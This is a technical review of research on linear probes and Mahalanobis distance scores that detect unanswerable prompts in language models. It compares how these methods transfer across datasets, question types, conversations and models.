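A high AUROC on held-out minimal pairs shows that a linear classifier can recover answerability from activations for the model, layer and kind of prompt tested, but not that the model has one general representation of answerability. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that claims about linear representations make sense only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. Its example is a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate at predicting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, a single label for "unanswerable" may fit a model's activations less well than separate labels for missing quantities and false premises.

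Linear probes can even succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) simulated a network with random weights whose input encoded two numbers. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered the numbers as well as it did from a trained network. Two numbers are much simpler than answerability, so a probe on a random network probably wouldn't match the results on SUM or MuSiQue. Running the same probe on an untrained language model would test this.

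A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Du and Hu tested this by adding their direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote its answer. In Mistral 7B, adding it made the model more likely to call answerable prompts invalid, and subtracting it made the model more likely to answer impossible ones. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those from a random direction. The effect was much less consistent in other models. In Qwen3 14B, adding the direction on mathematics prompts had an effect at most 7 points larger than adding the random direction, and adding large amounts of it turned most replies into gibberish.

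### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

Without such an intervention, models often answer prompts that a probe can identify as impossible. Du and Hu sorted the replies of four models to 386 impossible mathematics and Python prompts. The models acknowledged the problem in 184 replies and answered anyway in 202. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the problem in 24 of its 48 mathematics replies and answered anyway in the other 24, even though the direction separated its answerable and impossible mathematics prompts with an AUROC of 0.992. Every prompt began with "Answer concisely", which may have discouraged objections. A language model helped label the replies.

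Du and Hu suggest that models recognise impossible prompts but don't connect this to the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. The average cosine between the impossibility direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests was only 0.087. But a low ordinary cosine doesn't mean that two scores are unrelated, as the earlier example of two probes showed. The refusal direction separated answerable from impossible mathematics prompts with an average AUROC of 0.834, so the two directions are less independent than the cosine implies.

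An abstention rate and an AUROC aren't directly comparable, because a model might rank prompts well but rarely abstain. Wagner's experiment on CREPE helps separate poor ranking from a low tendency to abstain. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. Scoring each reply 1 for a challenge and 0 otherwise gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.74 − 0.57)/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.73 for the probe. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones, which gives 0.49, compared with 0.71 for its probe. The instruction made both models object much more often, but their objections still distinguished false premises from sound ones less well than the probes did.

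Prompting a model for a yes-or-no judgement sometimes works better. On SelfAware, Wagner prompted each model to judge whether it could answer the question correctly and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. On CREPE, the prompt was whether the question rested on a false premise. The AUROC was 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for Qwen2.5 3B, which classified nearly every question as sound.

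## Do probes work on other datasets and other kinds of unanswerable question?

In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each of three datasets, SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and tested it on the other two. The probes had F1 scores of 76% to 90% on the datasets they were trained on, depending on the model and dataset. Their scores were lower on the other datasets but still well above those of a baseline probe that used only the model's first layer, where each activation depends on a single token. Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the probes had largely learned something more abstract than features specific to one dataset.

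The first-layer probes were a weak baseline, though. Their F1 scores were only 15% to 48%, whereas labelling every test question unanswerable would score 67% on SQuAD 2.0, 82% on Natural Questions and 57% on MuSiQue. The datasets are also closely related. All three pair questions with passages, and Slobodkin and colleagues built the unanswerable prompts for two of them by substituting a similar paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. A probe that detects a mismatch between question and passage could work on all three but fail on a mathematics problem with a missing number.

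### Logistic probes and differences in means

Lavi and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, comparing a logistic probe with the difference-in-means direction. They used the same three datasets plus RepLiQA, whose documents aren't on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. On new prompts from the training dataset, the logistic probe detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On the other datasets, this share (the recall) fell by an average of 30.2% for the logistic probe and 7.4% for the direction.

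Those figures overstate the direction's advantage, because recall doesn't measure how many answerable questions are wrongly rejected. On MuSiQue, the directions fitted on other datasets detected 88% to 98% of the unanswerable questions but also rejected 48% to 84% of the answerable ones. Measured by F1 averaged over both classes, which reflects both kinds of error, the direction led by 1.8 to 11.9 percentage points on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, and the logistic probe led by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue. For each model, the direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of the 12 combinations of different training and test datasets.

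The direction's failure on MuSiQue came mostly from its threshold. In Llama, the direction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 had an average F1 of 49% on MuSiQue. Resetting the threshold with labelled MuSiQue questions raised it to 77%, the same as for the direction fitted on MuSiQue. With all the direction's thresholds reset this way, it beat the logistic probe in 11 of the 12 combinations for Llama and 10 for Gemma, but the comparison is unfair because the logistic probe kept its old threshold. AUROCs would show how much of the difference comes from how the two probes rank prompts.

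### Why the simpler probe might transfer better

A logistic probe can pick up small, consistent differences that exist in only one dataset. Suppose two coordinates separate the classes in the training data. The first reflects answerability, has a standard deviation of 1, and is on average 1.5 higher for unanswerable prompts. The second reflects a habit of the people who wrote the unanswerable questions, has a standard deviation of 0.1, and is on average 0.3 higher for those questions. The logistic probe divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are 1.5 and 30. The difference in means gives weights of 1.5 and 0.3.

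On the training dataset, the logistic probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and the difference in means has 0.86. On a new dataset written without the habit, the difference in means stays at 0.86, but the logistic probe falls to 0.68 because it puts most of its weight on a coordinate that contains only noise in that dataset.

If the habit instead affects the first coordinate and answerability the second, the logistic probe does better on the new dataset, with 0.97 against 0.52 for the difference in means. So the difference in means has an advantage only if dataset-specific cues tend to lie along directions of low variance. Lavi and colleagues' results on three of the four datasets are consistent with that, but they didn't test it.

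Limited data may also contribute to the gap. The logistic probe fitted thousands of weights jointly from 2,000 prompts, while a difference in means estimates each coordinate separately. Lavi and colleagues trained the logistic probe with cross-validation on the training dataset, which favours cues specific to that dataset. A stronger penalty moves a logistic probe towards the difference in means, so different tuning might remove some of the gap.

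The layer could also matter. The direction used a middle layer, so if the logistic probe used the final layer, as Slobodkin and colleagues' probe did, the comparison mixes the effect of the layer with that of the fitting method.

### Equations, yes/no questions and celebrities

All of those tests used ordinary questions about passages. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained linear probes for Gemma 2 on 2,000 SQuAD prompts and tested them on prompts of other types:

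- **Equations.** The prompt gives values such as n = 17 and u = 38 and asks for a result. The problem is unanswerable if it involves a variable with no value, as in n × t.
- **Yes/no questions.** The passage either settles the question or doesn't.
- **Celebrities.** The prompt names a person and asks how old they are. The person is either a well-known actor or has a randomly generated name.

The SQuAD probe's accuracy was about 0.9 on SQuAD but varied widely on the other prompts. It did well on equations at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20, and it did badly on celebrities at both layers. This may be because the probe learned to detect whether a passage contains an answer, while the celebrity questions depend on whether the model recognises a name.

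Accuracy on the new types of prompt also varied a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained on different samples of SQuAD prompts. This is surprising because the ten probes they trained had very similar weights. The equations may all score close to the fixed threshold used to calculate accuracy, so that a small change in the weights can push most of them to one side of it. Rewording the SQuAD instructions in five ways made little difference, so the probes weren't simply sensitive to any change in the prompt.

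The activations did contain the missing information. Heindrich and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For every dataset, they found a single feature that was more than 80% accurate when they used that dataset's labels to choose it. At layer 20, the features that worked well for equations, celebrities and yes/no questions were different from those chosen using SQuAD's labels.

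Probes transferred considerably worse when trained on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD. The unanswerable examples in the yes/no dataset combine questions and passages from similar entries, so they cover only one type of unanswerability. Training on them gives a probe no signal for detecting other types.

### Transfer between three kinds of unanswerability

Kamiński and colleagues made the most complete comparison. They trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Two of the datasets cover mathematics, two cover passages, and two cover questions that nobody can answer. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models. A two-way arrow means that the range covers both directions. "Mathematics" means SUM and UMWP.

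| Training and test data | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SUM ↔ UMWP | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 → MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics ↔ SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics ↔ SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics ↔ MuSiQue, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| SelfAware → SUM | 0.46 | 0.57 |

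The first three rows show that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind. Topic can't explain this when the test set is SUM or MuSiQue, because both versions of each question have the same topic. In mathematics, similar editing habits might explain some of the transfer, since a phrase such as "some positive integers" could mark a question as unanswerable in both SUM and UMWP. Training a word classifier on UMWP and testing it on SUM would check this.

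The results for probes transferred between mathematics and passages ranged from nearly perfect to much worse than guessing, and they depended heavily on the layer. When the layer was chosen on the original four datasets, every result between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 was above chance. Choosing the layer on all six datasets lowered the worst result from 0.66 to 0.38, even though the training and test data for that comparison did not change.

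Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but close to chance on SUM in every model. On its own, this result suggests that models represent questions whose answers nobody knows differently from problems that leave out necessary information.

### Does "nobody knows" have its own direction?

Kamiński and colleagues checked that interpretation in several ways, starting with the KUQ dataset. KUQ's two classes come from different sources, as SelfAware's do. A word classifier trained on either dataset had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so testing on KUQ can't show whether the SelfAware result depends on vocabulary.

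They then retrained the SelfAware probes without the vocabulary signal. The table gives the AUROC on SUM before and after this change, and the AUROC of ordinary KUQ probes at the two layers chosen earlier.

| Model | SelfAware | SelfAware, word cues removed | KUQ, four-dataset layer | KUQ, six-dataset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
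| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Removing word cues raised the AUROC in all six models, by more than 0.2 in three of them. In those three, the original probe apparently relied on vocabulary that is irrelevant to mathematics problems, which hid a signal that carries over. In Granite, the AUROC was still close to chance.

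If questions whose answers nobody knows have their own direction, a SelfAware probe should do better on KUQ than on mathematics. With word cues removed, average transfer between SelfAware and KUQ was higher than transfer from SelfAware to mathematics in four of the six models, but by only about 0.02 in three of those four. In both Gemma models, the SelfAware probe transferred better to mathematics.

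The angles between the directions were equally inconclusive. Kamiński and colleagues computed a difference in means for each kind of question and measured the angle between the nobody-knows direction and the plane containing the other two. In all six models, this angle was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between the mathematics and passage directions. After whitening, it was significantly smaller in three models and significantly larger in none. Whitened angles are closer to the quantity that determines AUROC in the transfer formula, but they depend on a noisy covariance estimate. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue reversed even the unwhitened result in both Gemma models.

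One check strengthened the case for separate directions. Before the first transfer test, Kamiński and colleagues decided that a model's results would count as evidence of separate representations if the average AUROC on other datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly. All six met it when each probe used the layer that worked best on its training dataset. But the rule uses an average over all pairs of datasets, so meeting it doesn't show that the nobody-knows questions are the ones that differ.

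Kamiński and colleagues therefore call the question unresolved and claim only that probes transfer within one kind of unanswerable question. A better test would need a dataset in which the same people write both answerable questions and questions that nobody can answer, on the same topics and in the same style.

### Conversations

A probe can fail when the format changes, even if the reason for abstaining stays the same. Kamiński and colleagues also applied probes trained on single prompts to each turn of their conversations, in which the user supplies one fact at a time. In three of the four models tested, these probes had an AUROC of only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, compared with about 0.93 for probes trained on the conversations.

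In 74% to 98% of conversations, the single-prompt probe indicated that the user had provided enough information one or two turns too early. A system that relied on it would stop asking questions before it had the information it needed.

One possible reason is that the early turns don't look like unanswerable questions. A conversation might start with "I made 6 trays of them", with no request for a result, whereas every unanswerable problem in SUM or UMWP includes one. The model's earlier replies explain little of the failure. In Granite, removing them raised the best AUROC at any layer only from 0.79 to 0.83.

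The first one or two layers worked best for this task, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85. Activations there mostly reflect individual words, so some of this success probably came from surface features of the text. Probes trained on mathematics transferred best to conversations, and those trained on nobody-knows questions transferred worst.

### One direction or several?

The results could mean either that a model has one direction for unanswerability and probes also pick up irrelevant cues specific to each dataset, or that the model has a separate direction for each kind of unanswerable question.

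In its simplest form, neither reading fits the results. If every probe combined a shared direction with unrelated cues, all of them would do better than chance on every dataset. But some probes had AUROCs of 0.17 and 0.20, which is possible only if some of the cues point the opposite way in the new data. If the directions for different kinds of unanswerable question were unrelated, AUROCs for transfer between kinds would stay near 0.5, but some probes reached 0.94 between mathematics and passages.

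Wagner argues that different kinds of unanswerable question share a direction of moderate strength. Probes trained on SelfAware reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE's false premises, only 0.01 to 0.06 below logistic probes trained on CREPE itself. The SelfAware probe also reached 0.76 on questions about invented countries, which have almost nothing in common with SelfAware's philosophical questions. A probe trained on the invented countries reached 0.64 on SelfAware.

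The datasets differ so much in wording that vocabulary can't easily explain these results. But Wagner tested the invented countries on only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and that test may have been easy, since output confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.90 on it, compared with about 0.5 on CREPE. The results are also compatible with several partly overlapping directions. Most of what a SelfAware probe uses to get 0.97 or more on its own dataset evidently doesn't help it on CREPE.

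Lavi and colleagues found a similar pattern with directions fitted on passages. After resetting the thresholds, they got F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware and 59% to 62% on CREPE. A direction for missing information therefore partly carries over to questions that nobody can answer, but less well to questions with false premises.

Steering provides another kind of evidence. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) computed difference-in-means directions for three reasons to abstain: ambiguity, invented entities and harmful requests. For each reason, it used 64 pairs of prompts built from the same template. For example, one prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and its partner asks about the 2006 film.

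Itai and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of Qwen3 4B, or subtracted it, and counted how often the model abstained. Each direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, mainly in the middle layers, while random directions had no effect. They conclude that the three directions share a component.

That component may have more to do with declining than with recognising a reason to decline, since adding the directions also made the model abstain more often on answerable questions. A model could detect ambiguity and invented names along separate directions and still use the same later step to produce a refusal. Steering along either direction would then increase refusals, but a probe for ambiguity wouldn't necessarily detect invented names.

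Itai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with directions fitted on answerable and unanswerable prompts from separate sources. These directions had smaller effects for all three reasons. This supports part of the first reading, since differences between sources seem to contaminate a difference in means.

The evidence fits partly overlapping directions better than a single direction or completely separate ones. The amount of overlap appears to differ between models, which could explain why the same check gives opposite results for Gemma and Granite.

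### Probes that predict errors

Researchers have found similar limits in probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-in-means directions on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the activation at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, and tested the directions on other datasets without refitting.

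| Test questions | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Simple calculations, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The direction worked well on simple calculations, so its failure seems specific to word problems that take several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions, but the simple calculations are arithmetic too. Before the model has worked through a multi-step word problem, its activations may contain little information about whether it will make a mistake. They must contain some, since directions fitted on GSM8K itself gave decent results there.

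The experiment also shows that the method that does better on the training dataset can do worse on other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the language model being tested. The classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA in five of the six models, but did worse in all six on cities and birth years. It had probably learned which trivia topics are difficult.

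Some probes for hallucinated answers failed more completely on other datasets. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a logistic probe for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on answers to SQuAD questions.

Much of the probe's success on RAGTruth came from distinguishing between tasks. The model hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of businesses, but in only about half of its summaries and answers to questions. A rule that labels every business description as hallucinated, without using any activations, had an AUROC of 0.71. Within each task, the probe's AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.69.

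The probe clearly relied on a cue specific to one dataset. This result is less informative about answerability probes, which target a property of the prompt instead of the answer and succeed on minimal pairs. The hallucination probe was also fairly weak even within a single task, so it had less signal that could transfer.

### Training on several kinds at once

If models have a direction shared across datasets, training on several datasets at once should help, because the shared part stays the same while cues specific to each dataset partly cancel out. Suppose the shared direction and the specific cues contribute equally to the separation within each dataset, and the best probe for any dataset has an AUROC of 0.98. By the transfer formula, a probe trained on one dataset has an AUROC of 0.86 on a new one. Averaging the probes from four datasets raises this to 0.91, and adding more datasets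 can't raise it above 0.93. If each kind of unanswerable question has its own unrelated direction instead, the AUROC on a new kind stays at 0.5 however many other kinds are in the training data.

Kamiński and colleagues ran this test with SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. They left out one kind of question at a time, trained a single probe on the rest, and tested it on the omitted kind.

| Kind left out | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
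|---|---|---|
| Missing information in mathematics | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Missing information in passages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Nobody knows | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The probe did especially well on questions with passages, given that it was trained only on mathematics problems and questions without passages. Its score on them is at least as high as that of a probe transferred from MuSiQue to SQuAD 2.0, two datasets of the same kind.

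But these figures are upper limits. For each kind left out, Kamiński and colleagues report results from the layer that worked best on it, and finding that layer requires labelled examples of that kind. In the four smaller models, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best, so someone without such labels could easily choose a layer that works much worse. The results support some overlap between the kinds, but they don't show that a pooled probe will work on a new kind in practice.

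Diverse training data also helped in the experiments on correctness. The direction fitted on TriviaQA generally transferred better than those fitted on narrower datasets, such as cities or Olympic medals. Most of the directions from narrower datasets were nearly perpendicular to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute TriviaQA's advantage to the variety of its questions, which gives a probe fewer dataset-specific patterns to exploit.

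If a system will face several known kinds of unanswerable prompt, training the probe on labelled examples of each is safer than relying on transfer. This may not take many examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Detecting unanswerable prompts may take more, because removing a number from a long problem changes the prompt less than replacing an easy trivia question with a hard one.

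## What do distance scores get wrong when prompts change?

Probes often fail on kinds of unanswerable prompt that were missing from their training data. Fitting a distance score requires no unanswerable prompts, so the score can't specialise in one kind, but it still may not generalise better than a probe.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes an image classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice. A probe trained on questions with missing quantities faces a similar problem with questions that nobody can answer.

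A distance score needs no labelled examples, but it depends on a reference set. Any large change in the prompts affects the score, even if it has no bearing on whether they can be answered. The score can therefore flag an answerable prompt because it is unfamiliar, or miss an unanswerable one because it resembles the reference set.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose a homework service fits a Mahalanobis distance on solvable English word problems, and three new prompts arrive:

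- "Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does he have?"
- "Tom has 3 apples and buys some more. How many apples does he have?"
- "Tom het 3 appels en koop nog 4. Hoeveel appels het hy?", which is the first problem in Afrikaans.

The service should abstain only on the second prompt, which differs from the first by one word. But the Afrikaans version may well get the highest distance, because it differs from the first in nearly every word.

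In the earlier examples with 4,096 coordinates, one shifted coordinate raised the squared distance by 9 on average, and small shifts in all the others raised it by about 369. The single shift can represent the missing number, and the small shifts the change of language.

1. Ordinary problems have an average squared distance of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. A threshold of 4,245 therefore rejects 5% of them.
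2. Problems with a missing number average 4,105, and about 6% of them exceed the threshold.
3. Afrikaans problems average 4,465, and about 99% of them exceed it.

The service would decline almost every solvable Afrikaans problem and try to answer 94% of the problems with a missing number. Raising the threshold until it answered 95% of the solvable Afrikaans problems would make it try to answer practically all the problems with a missing number.

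The sizes of these shifts are invented. A model that reads Afrikaans well might represent both versions of the problem in much the same way. Relative Mahalanobis distance could also help with the false alarm, because changing the language may raise the distances to the reference and background sets by similar amounts, which cancel out.

The first two prompts are a minimal pair, which is the hardest case for a distance score because only the effect of the missing number can separate them. One threshold also has to work for every topic, so the unanswerable problem about apples must score higher than solvable problems about trains and bank accounts.

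A miss isn't inevitable, though, since Du's distance from answerable prompts did give a useful signal on mathematics.

Both errors were already known from older text generators. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on translation models and chatbots. Some inputs were in a language closely related to the one the model knew, such as Catalan instead of Spanish or Afrikaans instead of Dutch, and others were news, legal or medical texts. They measured both how many unfamiliar inputs each detector caught and the quality of the output that remained after filtering. They report that detectors can remove inputs the model translates well and keep ones it translates badly, which makes the system worse overall. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' translation results, relative distance flagged news that the model translated unusually well.

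### Distances computed from responses

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores, including three Mahalanobis variants. The first two are the plain distance and the relative distance with web text as the background. The third, robust density estimation, compresses the activations into fewer coordinates, then estimates the mean and covariance while limiting the influence of outliers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The last column is a baseline that counts the tokens in the response.

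| Positive case | Mahalanobis | Relative | Robust | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response accepts that an invented entity exists | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Short factual answer is wrong | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Response isn't faithful to the supplied passage or data | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Response length beat every distance score on all three tasks. Plain and relative distance each ranked among the five worst uncertainty scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, which include a fourth task with long factual answers.

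These results show that a response can be close to the reference set and still be bad. They don't show what happens when prompts change, because the fitting examples came from the same task as the test examples. The activations were also averages over the response, so a system could compute these scores only after answering.

The AUROC of 0.27 means bad responses usually had smaller distances than good ones. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses needn't look unusual, since the same model writes them, but that would explain an AUROC of 0.5, not one this low.

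For invented entities, one likely reason is the reference set. The researchers fitted each distance on 1,000 examples without removing the failures. In the test data, Llama 2 7B failed by accepting the invented entity in 96% of its responses, and Mistral 7B did so in 94%. If the fitting examples were similar, most were failures, and the rare correct refusals would have scored as more unusual than the failures. The earlier single-coordinate calculation gave an AUROC of 0.94 when 10% of the reference prompts were unanswerable. By symmetry, it would give 0.06 if 90% were unanswerable.

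The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.18 for Llama 2 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B, which fits this explanation. Llama 2 13B accepted the invented entity in 83% of its responses, so the calculation predicts an AUROC well below 0.5 for it as well. The measured value was 0.60, so some other factor must also affect the AUROC.

Response length may explain why the distance score does poorly on the passage task. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so long responses should tend to lie closer to the reference mean. They also contain more unsupported claims. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses had at least one such claim, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The distance also did worse for models where length predicted errors better, which is consistent with this explanation.

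| Model | Response length | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.23 |

Noise in the covariance matrix is a less likely cause, because the robust variant, which first reduces the number of coordinates, did almost as badly.

Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on the passage task from 0.27 to 0.73, slightly better than that of response length. But knowing whether to reverse it would require labelled responses, and on invented entities, reversing it would lower the AUROC for Llama 2 13B from 0.60 to 0.40.

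### One Gaussian for several clusters

Mahalanobis distance with a single mean assumes the reference activations form one cluster. Darrin and colleagues found in 2022 that this assumption didn't hold for the text generators they tested.

Fitting one Gaussian to several clusters replaces one error with the other. Suppose the homework service tries to stop the false alarms by adding Afrikaans problems until they make up 5% of the reference set, with all other assumptions unchanged.

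- The squared gap between the English and Afrikaans averages is 369, so the variance along the line between them rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 369 ≈ 18.5.
- The average Afrikaans problem now has a squared distance only about 18 higher than the average English one, instead of 369 higher. With a threshold that rejects 5% of the reference set, false alarms on Afrikaans problems fall from 99% to about 7%.
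- Deviations along that line now count for much less. If a missing number shifts a prompt by 3 along it, the squared distance rises by about 0.5 instead of 9.

A prompt halfway between the two clusters also gets too low a distance score. Its squared distance rises by only about 4, even though it resembles nothing in the reference set. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem, as the earlier two-cluster example showed, but it doesn't separate nearby prompts that have answers from those that don't.

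Adding examples to the reference set can therefore be a good way to reduce false alarms, but only for prompt changes that developers anticipate. This limitation removes part of the advantage that a label-free score was supposed to have over a probe.

### The same distance on a different model

A distance that works on one model may fail on another. Janiak and colleagues tested this on 12 image models, using ImageNet photographs as the familiar images and five other collections as the unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 25% of unfamiliar images on the best model and 46% on the worst. Relative distance varied about as much and had the same average, 37%. A model's accuracy at classifying images did not reliably predict how well the distance worked on it.

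In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 image models and linked differences in the distance's performance to the lengths of the activation vectors. Large variation in length violates the Gaussian assumption, and dividing each vector by its length consistently improved performance. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, the same step helped 10 of the 12 models but increased the share of missed images by about 3 percentage points in the other two.

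They therefore divided each vector by a power of its length, choosing the power for each model using only familiar images. This lowered the average share of missed images to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% when dividing by the length itself and 37.2% without rescaling. The share still ranged from 25% to 46% across models, so rescaling doesn't remove the differences between them.

Janiak and colleagues chose the power by multiplying two properties of the familiar activations, the number of directions in which neighbouring activations spread out and how steeply the variance within a class falls from one direction to the next. Detection tended to be better in models where this product was lower. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a related idea to predict a shortlist of detectors to try on a new image classifier, based on eight measurements of how its activations and weights are arranged around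 the classes. This reduced the average loss from choosing an imperfect detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best single detector.

Some of this applies to text because the formula is the same. Mahalanobis distance still gives the most weight to directions with little variance, and long activation vectors can still distort it. The percentages don't apply to text, and neither study tested its predictions on language models. Both predictions rely on classes, which prompts don't have, so they would have to be adapted before anyone could test them on text.

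Using a distance score on a language model also requires choosing a layer, because each layer is a different representation and the distance may work on only some of them. Agnimo and colleagues say that the layer, the fitting data, the background text and the compression method may all have affected their results. They got AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.60 with the same distance and task on two Llama 2 models, which suggests that results vary a lot between text models too, although the two models also gave different responses.

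### Is distance the wrong thing to measure?

A more basic objection is that better fitting can't solve the problem, because distance doesn't measure whether the model can answer correctly. An activation may be far from the reference set even though the prompt isn't unusual in any way that matters, and the model may still answer an unusual prompt correctly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines the first gap, mostly in image classifiers. In one demonstration, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped.

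This part of the objection is weaker for language models, which learn from far more varied data. Probes succeed on minimal pairs, which shows that the models' activations often do contain the relevant difference. In a second experiment, which applies more directly, keeping only the directions that best revealed a particular collection of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so no one can choose in advance which directions a label-free score should keep.

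Even a perfect description of the familiar prompts doesn't guarantee the best distance score. In the paper's one-coordinate example, familiar inputs have mean 0, unfamiliar inputs have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Distance from the true familiar mean gives an AUROC of 0.86, while distance from a point far to the left of both groups gives 0.92. That point is a poor estimate of the familiar mean, but it works better because the unfamiliar inputs come from a group further to the right, and distance from 0 treats both sides alike. Finding out which side they are on requires examples of unfamiliar inputs or some other knowledge about them.

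The second gap matters more for abstention. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on output probabilities detected misclassified images best, while other kinds of score were best at detecting unfamiliar images.

One reply is that unfamiliarity is still a reason for caution. If a developer has tested a model only on English word problems, they can infer little from the results about how often it will be wrong on Afrikaans ones. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, quality was lower on most unfamiliar sources. A distance score can flag a prompt outside the range the developer has tested, without any assumption about what might go wrong.

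The reply is convincing, but it supports caution more than abstention. Suppose 10 of every 100 prompts are unfamiliar, and the model answers 30% of those wrongly, compared with 10% of the others. Abstaining on all 10 prevents 3 wrong answers but withholds 7 correct ones, and the error rate among the answers given falls only from 12% to 10%. Running an extra check on those prompts might be better than refusing to answer them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* similarly recommends that, for mild changes such as noise or images from a new hospital, developers should often aim for models that handle the change instead of just flagging it.

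The reply also applies only to high distances. A low distance means that the prompt resembles the reference set, but an unanswerable prompt can resemble it too, as the problem about Tom's unknown number of apples does. Answering whenever the distance is low would therefore be a mistake.

### Different kinds of change

Whether distance scores or probes are likely to generalise better depends on how the prompts change, and researchers have tested the two methods on different changes.

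| Change in the prompts | Distance score | Answerability probe | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic, source or language, still answerable | Rises, causing false alarms | Should stay low, unless the probe relies on the style of its training data | Ren and colleagues and Darrin and colleagues found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs can flag texts that a model translates well |
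| One detail makes the prompt unanswerable | Changes little, causing misses | Rises if the training data included that kind | Kamiński and colleagues' probes did well on minimal pairs; Du's distance gave a signal on mathematics prompts but not on factual ones |
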